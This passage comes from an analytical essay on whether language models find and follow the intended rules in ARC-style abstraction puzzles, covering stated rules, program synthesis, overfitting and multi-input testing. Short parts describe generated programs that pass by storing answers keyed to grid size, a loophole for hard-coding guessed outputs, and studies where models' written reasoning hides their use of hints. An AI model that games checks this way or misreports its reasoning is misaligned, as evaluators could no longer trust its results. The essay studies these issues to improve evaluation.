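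The same instability shows up across o3's four text settings (low or medium effort, with or without Python). In each setting, o3 stated the intended rule for 48% to 57% of test inputs, but for 86% of test inputs it stated the intended rule in at least one setting. So o3 could often find the intended rule but did not reliably choose it. A single run is weak evidence about which rules the model can find.

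### The human rules that nobody could grade

People missed the intended rule much less often than the models did, but the size of the gap is uncertain. For 18.8% of the correct human grids, the participant wrote no rule or one too unclear to label. The 7% miss rate for people was calculated with these grids in the total but not counted as misses. Excluding them raises the rate to 9%. If all of them were misses, the rate would be 26%, almost the same as for o3 and Gemini.

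That extreme is unlikely. Online workers have little reason to describe their rule carefully once their grid is right, so many of them probably understood the puzzle and described it badly. Even if half of the ungraded rules had missed the intended idea, the human figure would be about 17%, well below the 27% for o3 and Gemini. The comparison with Claude is less certain, because people would do no better than Claude if about 60% of the ungraded rules had missed the idea.

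The uncertainty matters more when the results are expressed as a share of all test inputs. People produced the right grid with the intended rule for at least 54% of inputs (73% × 0.74), compared with 55% for o3. If the ungraded rules resembled the graded ones, the human figure would be about 67%. People's true lead over o3 is probably around 12 points, but a tie is still possible. Nobody collected rules for the grids people got wrong, so we don't know how often they found the right rule but made a mistake applying it.

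The models also had to give a rule as part of their answer, and they write fluently by default. A grader may more readily credit a model's clear paragraph than a person's hasty note, which would make people look worse than they are.

### Rules from pictures

When the models saw pictures, the problem was reversed, and they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. With Python, o3 stated the rule for 40.0% of test inputs but got only 29.2% of the grids right. Claude stated it for 14.4% and got 6.9% right, and Gemini's gap, given earlier, was even larger. A score based only on grids would therefore make the models look worse at finding rules than they were.

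The next table breaks down o3's results at medium effort. The rule columns are calculated from Beger's percentages for correct and incorrect grids.

| | Correct grid | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Unintended share of the rules that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 77.1% | 55% | 28% | 34% |
| Text, with Python | 75.6% | 57% | 29% | 33% |
| Pictures | 5.6% | 30% | 6% | 16% |
| Pictures, with Python | 29.2% | 40% | 19% | 32% |

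Without Python, o3 stated the intended rule more than five times as often as it produced a correct grid. Beger's team found perceptual mistakes in about half of o3's answers even when it could use Python, and in 77% of Gemini's. Poor vision seems to have affected o3's stated rules as well as its grids, since it found the intended rule much less often from pictures than from text.

Newer models still have some trouble with pictures. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of analogy puzzles, compared text-only prompts with prompts that also included images. Most models did worse with the images, but GPT-5.2 did better, though only when graders overlooked typos.

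The picture results are also relevant to an objection to comparing the models with people. People saw coloured shapes while the models read digits, so no participant could have used Gemini's trick of sorting by colour number. People might have used it too if they had been given digits, and Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are disputing a claim others had already made, that high scores on this same text prove humanlike abstraction. The reply is fair, but it leaves open whether people would find better rules than the models if both were given the puzzles in the same form.

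Working from numbers may well encourage unintended rules, judging by the last column of the table. When o3 worked from pictures alone, 16% of the rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended, about half the share for text. With Python, which can turn a picture back into an array of numbers, the share rose to 32%. The pattern was similar at low effort, with 13% for pictures, 21% for pictures with Python and 28% for text. Another possible explanation is that o3 found a fitting rule for only 36% of the pictures, and these may have been the easiest puzzles, in which the intended rule is obvious.

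Beger's team also counted words and found that people's rules more often mentioned objects, squares or lines, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values. This is weak evidence about abstraction, because a solver who is shown rows of numbers will naturally write about rows and numbers.

### Whether the model used the rule it stated

All of this assumes that the model produced the grid by applying its stated rule, rather than, for example, reproducing a memorized answer and generating the rule afterwards.

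Beger's team checked whether each stated rule described the grid that came with it, leaving out unclear rules and grids in an invalid format. When the puzzles were given as text, the rule matched the grid in 98% of o3's answers, 95% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's. The figures for pictures were similar. This is a weak test when the grid is correct, because several rules can describe the same grid. On the row 2 3 9, for example, "take the middle cell" and "take the median digit" both give 3.

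Wrong grids are better evidence of whether a model followed its stated rule. If a model produced a wrong grid by accident and then invented a rule to explain it, that rule would rarely fit all the demonstrations too. But about half of o3's wrong grids came with rules that fit every demonstration, and nearly all of its rules matched its grids. The simplest explanation is that o3 followed those rules, or equivalent ones. Doubt remains about correct grids with the intended rule, especially since ConceptARC has been public since 2023.

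Studies of models' written reasoning support that doubt. In a common test, the experimenter puts a hint about the answer in the prompt and checks whether the model's written reasoning discloses that it used the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models mentioned such hints less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran hint tests on models with downloadable weights and found a difference of 50 percentage points between the model families that disclosed hints most and least often. A result for o3 may therefore not apply to another company's model.

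A high score also doesn't show that a model's answers follow from the rules it states. *RFEval* (2026) inserted faulty reasoning into models' answers and checked whether the rest of the answer followed from it. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how faithfully the answers followed the reasoning (a correlation of 0.09).

An experimenter could adapt this method to grid puzzles by replacing the model's stated rule with a different one that also fits the demonstrations, then letting the model continue. For example, "keep the largest object" could become "keep the leftmost object". The written rule controls the answer if the output grid changes to match it, but not if the model still keeps the largest object.

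Another option is to have the model commit to a rule first and then check whether it follows that rule on new cases. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) asked people and vision-language models what percentage of an object has to be a certain colour before they would call it that colour, then used pictures of partly recoloured objects to test whether they kept to their own thresholds. The people mostly kept to theirs, while the models did not. Judging colours is very different from solving puzzles, but the test is easy to copy and does not require access to the model's internals.

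Models can also follow a rule they cannot state. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024), researchers trained GPT-3 to sort texts by simple rules, such as whether a text contains exactly one of two words. By default, the trained model could not state the rule. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that training had merely attached a simple classifier to the model's last layer, where the part of the model that produces explanations could not access it. The same could happen with test-time training, so if a model trained this way states a poor rule, that is only weak evidence that it has no rule.

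### Stating a rule and failing to apply it

The cases where Claude stated a good rule but produced a wrong grid are an example of an older finding. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 propose rules for four kinds of puzzle. They then compared the results when a conventional program applied each rule to new inputs with the results when GPT-4 applied the rule itself.

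| Puzzles | Program applies GPT-4's rule | GPT-4 applies its own rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which objects switch on a machine | 82.5% | 77.8% |
| Translating an invented language | 93.3% | 67.6% |
| Changing lists of numbers | 71.2% | 65.8% |
| Grids of 5×5 cells | 18.7% | 10.8% |

In the invented language, "siun" might mean blue and "mcneilt" might mean that the word before it appears three times, so "siun mcneilt" becomes blue blue blue. GPT-4 worked out most of these grammars but often made mistakes applying them to longer phrases.

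Qiu's team calls it puzzling that a model could fail to use its own rules, and emphasises the share of languages for which all ten test phrases were right, which fell from 85% to zero when GPT-4 applied the grammar itself. This all-or-nothing score makes GPT-4's moderate error rate look like complete failure. A solver that gets each phrase right 67.6% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only about 2% of the time.

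On the small grids, GPT-4 got 33.1% of the grids right when it answered directly, compared with 18.7% when a program applied the rules it had written. Yet its direct answers were right on all three test grids for only 13.8% of puzzles, slightly fewer than the 14.6% for written rules. Direct answers were therefore often right for one input and wrong for another in the same puzzle. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that some correct answers did not come from the underlying rule. Slips in applying the right rule could cause the same pattern, but they don't easily explain why GPT-4 did so much better on individual grids without its written rules.

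GPT-4's written rules for these grids were also strange. In one puzzle, a yellow piece falls, and any row it completes disappears. One person wrote, "Drop the object. If a full row is created, delete it". GPT-4 instead listed conditions for changing each number according to its neighbours. When the researchers showed GPT-4 examples that its rule got wrong, it tended to add an exception instead of proposing a different kind of rule, as when "remove the value 2" became "remove the value 6 if it is present, and otherwise remove the value 2". These rules look a lot like the case-by-case rules that Beger's team later found in o3.

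### Answering from similar examples

In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for answers that did not depend on a rule. They showed models five examples of a change to a short list of numbers, then asked for the rule in one test and the output for a new list in another. With three-number lists, GPT-4o gave the right output 68% of the time but the right rule only 41% of the time. For Claude 3.5 the figures were 79% and 44%.

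One rule replaces the first two numbers with the sum of the last two, so 3 4 7 becomes 11 11 7. A model that has seen 3 3 7 become 10 10 7 could get this answer without knowing the rule, by noticing that the middle number is one higher and changing the 10s to 11s.

To test whether models rely on resemblance, Li's team controlled how close the examples were to the new list. With lists of five numbers, GPT-4o got 66% right when the examples were random. It got 84% right when no number in any example differed from the new list by more than one, and 49% when every number differed by more than one. After it solved a problem with close examples, it did well on other lists near the first one and worse on lists further away. These results are what one would expect if the model relied on resemblance.

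Li and colleagues conclude that language models are poor at reasoning from rules and good at reasoning from neighbours, meaning examples close to the test case. The claim about neighbours is well supported, but the claim about rules is too strong. GPT-4o still solved about half the problems when every example was far from the test case, and resemblance to those examples would have helped little.

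The gap between stating rules and giving outputs is also hard to interpret. To check whether the output test was just easier to guess, the team changed one example so that it broke the rule. Accuracy fell by similar proportions in both tests, so lucky guessing is an unlikely explanation. But putting a rule into words may be harder than using it, for people as well as models.

The gap also depended on whether the model reasoned in writing before answering. In a later comparison on number lists, GPT-4o got 76% of outputs and 46% of rules right when it answered immediately, and 57% of outputs and 50% of rules right when it reasoned in writing first. Written reasoning narrowed the gap from 30 points to 7, mostly by making the outputs less accurate, perhaps because the model stopped using a shortcut that had worked. Since today's reasoning models always reason in writing first, the original gap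 probably overstates how often they answer without a rule.

A later study, *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), tested newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, on text games with hidden rules. Models that stated the rules better also tended to play more efficiently, with a correlation of 0.54 across 48 combinations of model and game task. The correlation for people was higher, at 0.85. A generally stronger model will be better at both stating rules and playing, so the correlation does not show that the models used their stated rules to play. The study also notes that a model may succeed by retrieving examples it has already seen.

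There is less evidence about the strongest current models. Beger's team tested models from 2025 and did not repeat the rule grading on newer ones. *Reasoning Like Humans* reports that current high-scoring models still identify concepts much less reliably than they produce correct grids. This result needs independent confirmation because it comes from a preliminary test on ConceptARC, and the paper uses it to argue for a new kind of model.

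### How people and models go wrong

Beger's human data include no stated rules for incorrect grids, so they cannot show whether people and models make the same kinds of mistakes. *H-ARC* (2024), the source of the earlier figures for 1,729 crowd-workers on ARC-AGI-1, concluded that people and machines make different kinds of errors. But it compared people with the solvers of the time, which still performed worse.

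LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, used the same human data to work backwards from each wrong grid to a rule that could have produced it. After removing likely slips, such as grids with only one or two wrong cells, they took a program for the intended rule and had a language model suggest changes to a few lines. They ran each altered program and kept it only if it reproduced the wrong grid. They found such a program for 49% of the remaining human errors. For two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the figure was 51% to 63%, depending on the model and its reasoning effort.

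Psychologists have long explained children's arithmetic mistakes as small bugs in a correct procedure. A child who writes 52 − 17 = 45 has probably subtracted the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. There is much less evidence about the rules children use in abstraction puzzles. The earlier result on unfamiliar alphabets, from *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, concerns children's accuracy, not the rules behind their wrong answers. Qiu's team mentions earlier experiments in which three- and four-year-olds worked out within two trials whether an object sets off a machine. GPT-4, answering directly, got all four questions right for only 28% of its machine puzzles, but the children's version was too different for a direct comparison.

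In one puzzle in LeGris's study, the solver must colour every shape blue except the odd one out, which should be red. The most common human mistake was to make the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two demonstrations but not the third. Picking the wrong feature in this way was the most common type of error for people (45% of the errors the method could explain) and for Qwen (64%).

People also settled for rules that fitted some of the demonstrations but not all, which accounted for about 21% of their explained errors. On the public training puzzles, 41% of these partial rules fitted the first demonstration or the first few, and only 17% fitted the last ones. LeGris and colleagues suggest that people check a rule against the demonstrations in order and stop too soon. Puzzle authors may also put the simplest demonstration first, which would produce the same pattern even if people checked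 every demonstration. Partial fits were more common among Qwen's errors, at 40%.

Very few of these rules fitted every demonstration: 1.7% for people, 3% for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort and 6.7% for Qwen. The corresponding figure for o3's wrong grids in Beger's study was 52%. The models and puzzles were different, but the method probably accounts for much of the gap. LeGris's search replaces lines in the intended program and never adds any, so it can find "pick the rightmost shape" but would probably miss a roundabout rule like Gemini's sorting by size and colour number. It would then undercount the elaborate unintended rules that models often seem to use. A program that reproduces a wrong grid may also differ from the rule the solver used. In a test on planted errors, the method identified the right type of error 76% of the time.

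People and models tended to have trouble with different puzzles. The correlation between puzzle difficulty for people and for a model was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model settings. Extra arithmetic appeared in 10% to 16% of the models' errors and about 5% of people's, while people more often left out a single drawing or colouring step. But the classifiers LeGris's team trained to tell human errors from machine errors on the same puzzle could not reliably do so for the two model settings that were more accurate than people.

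## Having the model write the rule as a program

When a model states its rule in plain English, a person has to judge what the statement means, and the model may have produced its grid some other way. Both problems largely disappear if the model writes the rule as a program and a computer runs the program to make the grid. For the one-row puzzles used earlier, "keep the largest object" might look like this in Python:

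```python
def transform(row):
    objects = find_objects(row)
    largest = max(objects, key=len)
    return [c if i in largest else 0 for i, c in enumerate(row)]
```

Here `find_objects` is a ready-made function that lists the positions of each object's cells. Anyone can read the program, run it on thousands of new rows and see where it fails. There is also no doubt that this rule produced the answer. It is less clear how the model came up with the program, or how much of the work the model did.

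### Propose, run, repair

Most program-writing systems work in roughly the same way:

1. The model reads the demonstrations, and usually the test input, and writes many candidate programs.
2. A computer runs each program on the demonstration inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs.
3. The system discards the programs that fail, or shows the model what they got wrong and asks for a repair.
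4. The system runs the surviving programs on the test input. If they disagree, a vote decides which grids to submit.

A model can also predict the output grid directly instead of writing a program. It then always has an answer, whereas a program search may find nothing that fits the demonstrations. But a predicted grid can't be checked against them, so nobody knows whether it is right until the puzzle is graded.

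Researchers call program writing "induction" and direct prediction "transduction". These names can mislead, because a model that predicts the grid directly may have inferred a rule without writing it down.

### One network trained both ways

*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024; a different Li from the one behind *MIRAGE*) compared the two methods under unusually equal conditions, by training copies of the same small language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on the same artificial puzzles. Some copies learned to write the program behind each puzzle, and others learned to write the output grid.

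To make the puzzles, the team wrote programs that solve 100 of the public ARC training puzzles and generate new inputs for them. Larger language models then recombined these programs into 100,000 new puzzles. The table shows accuracy on the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts per puzzle. The combined system uses a program if one fits the demonstrations, and otherwise uses the predicted grid.

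| Version | Writing programs | Predicting the grid | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 puzzles, described by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| 100,000 puzzles, described by GPT-4 | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% |
| Larger training sets, 20,000 programs per puzzle, test-time training for the grid predictor | 38.0% | 43.0% | 56.8% |
| Cut-down version with a few hundred programs per puzzle | 14.0% | 32.3% | 36.5% |

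In the second row, the separate scores add up to 34%, but the combined system solved 26.5%. The two methods therefore both solved at most about 7.5% of the puzzles, less than half of what either solved alone. Chance doesn't explain why they solved different puzzles, because when Li and colleagues retrained the models from different random starting points, the program writers kept solving much the same puzzles as one another, and so did the grid predictors.

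The models that wrote programs were better at exact calculation, such as counting in ConceptARC, and at rules with several parts. The models that predicted grids were better at perceptual judgments, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. This is probably because counting cells takes one line of code, while "more horizontal" is easy to see but hard to define for irregular shapes.

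A model that can't write a working program for a puzzle may still solve it. Predicting the output grid directly doesn't prove that a model is matching patterns, either. The grid predictors were trained on grids that programs produced, and they may have learned to carry out steps similar to those programs' internally. Li and colleagues note that, with unlimited training, models that write programs and models that predict grids should in theory give the same answers.

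The split also looks less sharp in the stronger version. By the same calculation, up to 24% of puzzles could have been solved by both methods, or nearly two-thirds of those the program writer solved. Some of this overlap is inevitable, because two good solvers will solve more of the same puzzles than two poor ones.

### Learning from failed programs

Later systems search more extensively. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) describes one called SOAR. For each puzzle, a language model writes 3,000 programs from scratch and then makes 3,000 repairs, mostly to the programs that did best on the demonstrations. The final vote gives more weight to programs that get more demonstrations right.

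SOAR then trains the model on its own attempts, including the failures. A program that gives the wrong outputs for its puzzle is still a correct solution to a new puzzle that pairs the same inputs with those outputs. For example, if the model writes "keep the leftmost object" when the answer was "keep the largest", SOAR can use the program's outputs to make a valid practice puzzle about leftmost objects.

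These are some of the results on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation puzzles:

| Model | One program | 6,000 programs | 3,000 programs and 3,000 repairs | After SOAR training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 7B | 1.0% | 5.6% | 14.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 32B | 1.5% | 12.9% | 25.3% | 44.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.5% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 45.5% |

The first three columns use the same weights, so the smallest model's rise from 1% to 14% came entirely from extra attempts and feedback. Repairing programs also helped far more than writing the same number of new ones. The models could evidently make some use of the errors they were shown. That is better evidence of reasoning about the rule than finding a correct program by chance among thousands of guesses.

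The last column is harder to interpret because most of the smallest model's improvement depended on programs that other models had written. When it trained only on its own attempts, it reached 19.9%. Training on attempts pooled from all five models in the study, most of them larger, raised its score to 33.0%, and further practice on the evaluation puzzles, without their answers, produced the rest of the gain. A vote across all five models solved 52%.

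The method has not carried over easily to harder puzzles. Trelis reports in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that two developers spent about three months extending SOAR to ARC-AGI-2 and scored 1.67% on the semi-private set, or two puzzles out of 120.

### Programs that fit the demonstrations and fail the test

A program can reproduce every demonstration and still contain the wrong rule. Li and colleagues found that about 9% of the programs that fitted the demonstrations gave the wrong test output.

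That figure counts programs, so it could understate the share of puzzles affected. Suppose a search finds 1,000 fitting programs for an easy puzzle, all correct, and two for a hard one, both wrong. Only 0.2% of the programs are wrong, but the search has failed on half the puzzles. In Li's experiment, wrong programs were in the minority on about half of the affected puzzles, where a vote among the programs would usually have given the right answer.

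In SOAR's results, at least one program produced the correct test grid for 57.25% of the 400 evaluation puzzles, but the vote selected a correct grid for only 52%. The system therefore found the right answer to 21 puzzles but didn't submit it. Some of those answers may have come from programs that failed a demonstration, so overfitting may not explain all 21 losses.

The more programs a search tries, the more likely it is to find one that fits the demonstrations by a wrong rule. Suppose one program in 1,000 fits a puzzle's demonstrations by a wrong rule and one in 10,000 fits by the right one. Among 6,000 candidates, we should expect six wrong fits and 0.6 right ones. The search is almost certain to find something that fits, but has only a 45% chance of finding the right rule. With 60,000 candidates, the right rule will almost certainly appear, but wrong fits will still outnumber right ones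 by ten to one. Voting can overcome this only if the wrong programs produce different outputs for the test grid, because if they all keep the leftmost object, for example, their shared answer will get the most votes.

Some programs contain no real rule. Pourcel and colleagues found programs in SOAR's output that checked the size of the input grid and returned a stored answer for each size. One had separate answers for grids of 13×13, 17×12, 13×18 and 17×19 cells. Such programs are lookup tables written in Python, and they can distort the vote.

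Pourcel's team suggests removing such programs by checking whether the code contains an output grid. This check catches the crudest cases but would miss `x[4] = 0`, the earlier program that deletes the fifth cell and happens to fit both demonstrations.

Showing the model the test input creates another loophole. The model could guess the output grid directly, then write a program that returns that guess for any input of the same size. Hiding the test input makes some puzzles harder, because seeing it can legitimately help a solver choose between rules. But if a model writes a working program without seeing the test input, the program can't contain a guess made for that particular grid.

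To measure overfitting more directly, experimenters can hold back one demonstration during the search and check how many of the programs that fit the others also predict it. They can also swap outputs between demonstrations, so that the puzzle no longer has a sensible rule, and count how often the search still finds a program that fits. If it does so for 30% of these scrambled puzzles, finding a program that fits a real puzzle is weak evidence that the search has found the rule.

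### Programs for whole games

The games in ARC-AGI-3 allow a stronger test because every move produces a new example. A system can write a program that predicts what each action will do, make a move, and compare the result with the prediction.

In Schema, a harness by Zeng and colleagues, the model writes the rules of a game as a program. It first has to decide what the objects are in a 64×64 grid of colour numbers, since the game doesn't identify them. Once the program matches everything that has happened so far, the model searches inside it for a winning sequence of moves, which uses no real actions. It then plays those moves in the game and revises the program if something unexpected happens.

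*Schema* (2026), the research paper on the system, tests which parts matter by replacing the program with a prose description in one experiment and removing the checking, the planning and the monitoring of moves in others. In a game called AR25, the model changed how its program identified the active piece. The new version made better predictions on the current level, but its agreement with the full record of the game fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. The system would have accepted the change if it hadn't checked the program against that record. The final program, produced with the check in place, reproduced 99.6% of the record. The same overfitting affects grid puzzles, but a game provides far more examples to expose it.

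*Tycho*, a similar system, sometimes chooses moves that test an uncertain part of its program. In one game described in *Tycho* (2026), the program predicted that a green token would pass through a purple band and land in a particular cell. The twelfth action confirmed the prediction, and the rest of the plan worked without correction. The system finished in 45 actions, compared with a baseline of 132. A prediction made in advance is much better evidence of a rule than a program adjusted afterwards to fit what happened.

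NVIDIA's system also saved a working model of the game as code in 22 of 25 games, according to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games with this system and 13.3% with the official harness. The researchers replaced the games' names with meaningless labels so the model could not use a name to recall what it knew about a game.

OpenAI's memory settings alone raised the same model's score by 25 points, to 38.3%, so the programs can't be credited with the whole 72-point gain. The settings' gain is about a third of that total, although the two gains may not add up.

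A model can also score highly without writing a complete program of the game. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, describes research on a method called PRO-LONG that keeps the game's history in a log and retrieves only the relevant parts. PRO-LONG scored about as well as Schema and another specialised harness while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens. The company's own agent, based on this method, wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games, so code was still useful. But a script can look up an earlier move without expressing a rule of the game, so researchers would have to read the scripts to see how many contain one.

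Some prizewinners in the 2026 competition used similar ideas. According to Faisal, the winners of the paper prize, Alexis Fox and co-authors, give the model a full history of what it saw and did and let it search that history with code. Tufa Labs, which won the ARC-AGI-3 competition, had earlier won a milestone prize with a small open model that writes and runs Python as it plays. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs found the model did worse with hand-crafted tools than when it was left to improvise. This counts against the idea that most of the reasoning was in the tools rather than the model. Reki, the runner-up for the milestone prize, had a model look at pictures of recent frames and choose its next few actions without writing a program.

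### Crediting the model, the search or the language

A working program shows that the whole system found a rule. Researchers can remove or replace one part of the system at a time to find out how much the language model contributed.

The simplest test allows the model one program and no repairs. Pourcel and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 solved 8% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles this way, Claude Sonnet 4 about 21% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 38%. These scores involved no outside search, although a reasoning model such as Gemini can try out and reject ideas in its written reasoning before it answers.

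Case and Danger built a program search with no neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). It scored 13.3% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle. A search guided by human-designed pattern detectors can therefore find correct programs. A combination of their search and NVARC, the purely neural system that won the 2025 competition with 24.0%, scored 31.5%. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that programs and direct prediction tend to solve different puzzles.

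Other systems combine a model with a conventional search, so their contributions can be separated. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Dyachenko in which a language model writes the first programs and a genetic algorithm then alters and recombines them without further help. On 60 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the model solved two on its own, and the search solved four more. The search probably benefited from starting with the model's programs, so a fair comparison would also need a run starting from random programs.

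The opposite experiment keeps the search and changes the model. The AI company Imbue (2026) reports that its evolutionary search raised the score of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 to 2.8 times its unaided score, and reached 95% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A search that multiplies a weak model's score clearly contributes a lot. For a strong model, the unaided score matters more than the gain from search, because a model that already solves most puzzles has little room to improve.

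The programming language can also contain part of the answer, as Xu's object descriptions did for GPT-4. The program at the start of this section relies heavily on `find_objects`. Li and colleagues gave their models a library with functions for finding objects, detecting symmetries and drawing lines, though the models could also write any other Python. If accuracy collapsed without the object finder, the people who wrote the library would deserve much of the credit for the abstraction, but that credit would shift to the model if it wrote its own version.

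Favole and colleagues address this by searching over ways to divide the grid into objects as well as operations on those objects. Moving a shape takes one step if the program treats it as a single object, but may take many if the program treats it as separate cells. Their system uses no language model, so any puzzle it solves is evidence about the search and the concepts its designers supplied.

The program may not need to be written in a programming language. Jeremy Berman scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1 with a system that evolves Python functions, and later 79.6% with one that evolves instructions in English. Berman says in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that the basic design stayed the same. But the first system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second used the newer Grok 4, so the improvement can't be attributed to English. Testing both languages with the same model would show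 whether English helped. English instructions may also be easier to write for perceptual rules, but a model has to carry them out, so we again can't be sure it followed them.

Human knowledge can enter through the harness too. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Someone who saw only the first score could have credited the model with rules that the harness helped supply.

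The same question applies to Yi-Chia Chen's winning ARC-AGI-2 system. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but Chen's score doesn't show how much each contributed. The code is public, so researchers can rerun the system with a smaller search, a different model or fewer built-in functions, and see which change most reduces the number of puzzles it solves.

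## Testing one rule on many inputs and in several uses

If a model writes its rule as a program, researchers can run the program on thousands of new grids to see whether the rule holds. A model that answers directly is usually tested only once per puzzle, because nearly all of the public ARC puzzles have only one test input. Suppose an unintended rule gives the right grid for 30% of a puzzle's possible inputs. A model that follows this rule will pass a test with one input 30% of the time, but a test with ten random inputs only about six times in a million. Even if the unintended rule works on 80% of inputs, the model will pass all ten only 11% of the time.

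An experimenter can also ask a model to use the same rule in different ways. A person who knows that the rule is "keep the largest object" can usually spot a pair of grids that breaks it, repair that pair, or make up a new example. Of two large-scale studies from autumn 2026, one tested rules on many inputs and the other tested them in several uses.

### Earlier tests with more inputs

Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, tested the program that came second in the 2020 ARC competition. It had solved a puzzle in which objects move to a red boundary, but it solved only 8% of the new puzzles they wrote about boundaries. Those puzzles also had new rules, so the result is better evidence of the program's grasp of the concept than of the rule it used for the original puzzle.

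Lee, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o five tries at each of the 400 public training puzzles, and it solved 83 of them at least once. They then used RE-ARC to make 100 new inputs for each of those 83 puzzles, keeping the rule the same. GPT-4o scored below 10% on 57.8% of these puzzles and reached 60% on only eight, which had simple rules such as mirroring a pattern.

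This probably makes GPT-4o look worse than it was. A model with a 10% chance of solving a puzzle has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in five tries, so some of the 83 were lucky successes. RE-ARC's inputs also often go beyond anything in the demonstrations. *PotARCin*, the study of several uses, checked programs that newer models had written for the same 400 puzzles. Between 57% and 79% of the programs worked on inputs that resemble the demonstrations, but only about 3% worked on RE-ARC's.

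Extra test inputs, like extra demonstrations, help only if the rival rules give different answers on them. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) use the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of an operation called "quus". It gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. A thousand sums with numbers below 57 would not show whether someone was using addition or quus.

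### ConceptARC-100

For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a generator that builds whole puzzles from a layout of objects, a selector that picks some of them, and an action that changes the ones picked. In one puzzle, the layout contains a hollow yellow rectangle, the selector picks the objects inside it, and the action turns them green. Replacing the selector with one that picks objects above a reference object makes a puzzle about "above and below" instead.

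The team used the generator to make ConceptARC-100, which has 100 new puzzles for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts, or 1,600 in total. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test inputs. A research assistant checked every puzzle and found that 6.2% had inconsistently applied rules or ambiguous demonstrations, and the team corrected these. A second check found only four more faulty puzzles. The checkers could see the test examples while judging, though, so a rule may have looked more obvious to them than it would to someone solving the puzzle.

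The researchers gave the puzzles to eight language models with downloadable weights, three times each, and also trained two small networks on them from scratch. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B did best, getting 63.5% of test inputs correct, ahead of Google's Gemma 4 31B with 58.0% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with 45.4%.

### Some inputs right and others wrong

Qwen could have scored 63.5% by having a 63.5% chance of getting each input right, whatever the puzzle, or by finding a perfect rule for 63.5% of the puzzles and getting every input wrong on the rest. The table compares these two extremes with Qwen's actual results.

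| | At least one of ten inputs right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
| The same independent chance on every input | over 99.9% | 1.1% (0.635¹⁰) |
| A perfect rule or nothing | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.2% | 23.2% |

Qwen's results fall between the extremes. It solved all ten inputs of a puzzle far more often than it would if its success on each input were independent of the others, so its successes cluster on particular puzzles, as expected if it has a good rule for some of them. But on 70% of puzzles it got some inputs right and others wrong.

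Models have trouble answering a puzzle consistently, as Mondorf and colleagues conclude, but Qwen may still have had the rule for some of the other 77% of puzzles. A model that has the right rule and applies it correctly 95% of the time will get all ten inputs right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 90% reliability, this falls to 35%.

However, slips alone are unlikely to explain the results. Suppose Qwen had the right rule for some puzzles and applied it correctly to 90% of inputs, but got every input wrong on the others. To average 63.5%, it would need the right rule for about 71% of puzzles. It would then get all ten inputs right on about 25% of puzzles, which is close to the real figure, but it would get at least one right on only 71%, well below the real figure of 93%. So on roughly a fifth of the puzzles, Qwen got at least one input right without a rule it could apply that reliably.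 It may have had an unintended rule that works on some inputs, or it may have had the right rule but often made errors in processing the grids.

Faulty puzzles could explain some of the failures, but probably not most. For 68.9% of the puzzles, each of the ten inputs was solved by at least one model. Qwen solved all ten inputs for at most about a third of these puzzles.

Giving the model the same inputs again could help distinguish slips from a wrong rule. Slips should mostly fall on different inputs each time, whereas a wrong rule should keep failing on the same ones. The model may also fail repeatedly on large grids, so it helps to compare its wrong answers with those a rival rule would give. The generator makes this fairly easy, because replacing a puzzle's selector (for example, "inside" with "outside") produces the rival rule's exact grid. The study counted answers that hit the token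 limit as wrong, so they need a separate category.

It would also help to know how consistent people are. In the original ConceptARC study, Moskvichev and colleagues found that participants made many careless mistakes, such as making an output grid one row too large. But each participant saw only one of a puzzle's three test inputs, so we can't tell from the data how often a person who solves one input would solve the others. People have checked ConceptARC-100 but have not been tested on its puzzles.

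### Easy and hard concepts

Qwen's accuracy on ConceptARC-100 depends heavily on the concept. These are some of its scores on the original benchmark and the new one:

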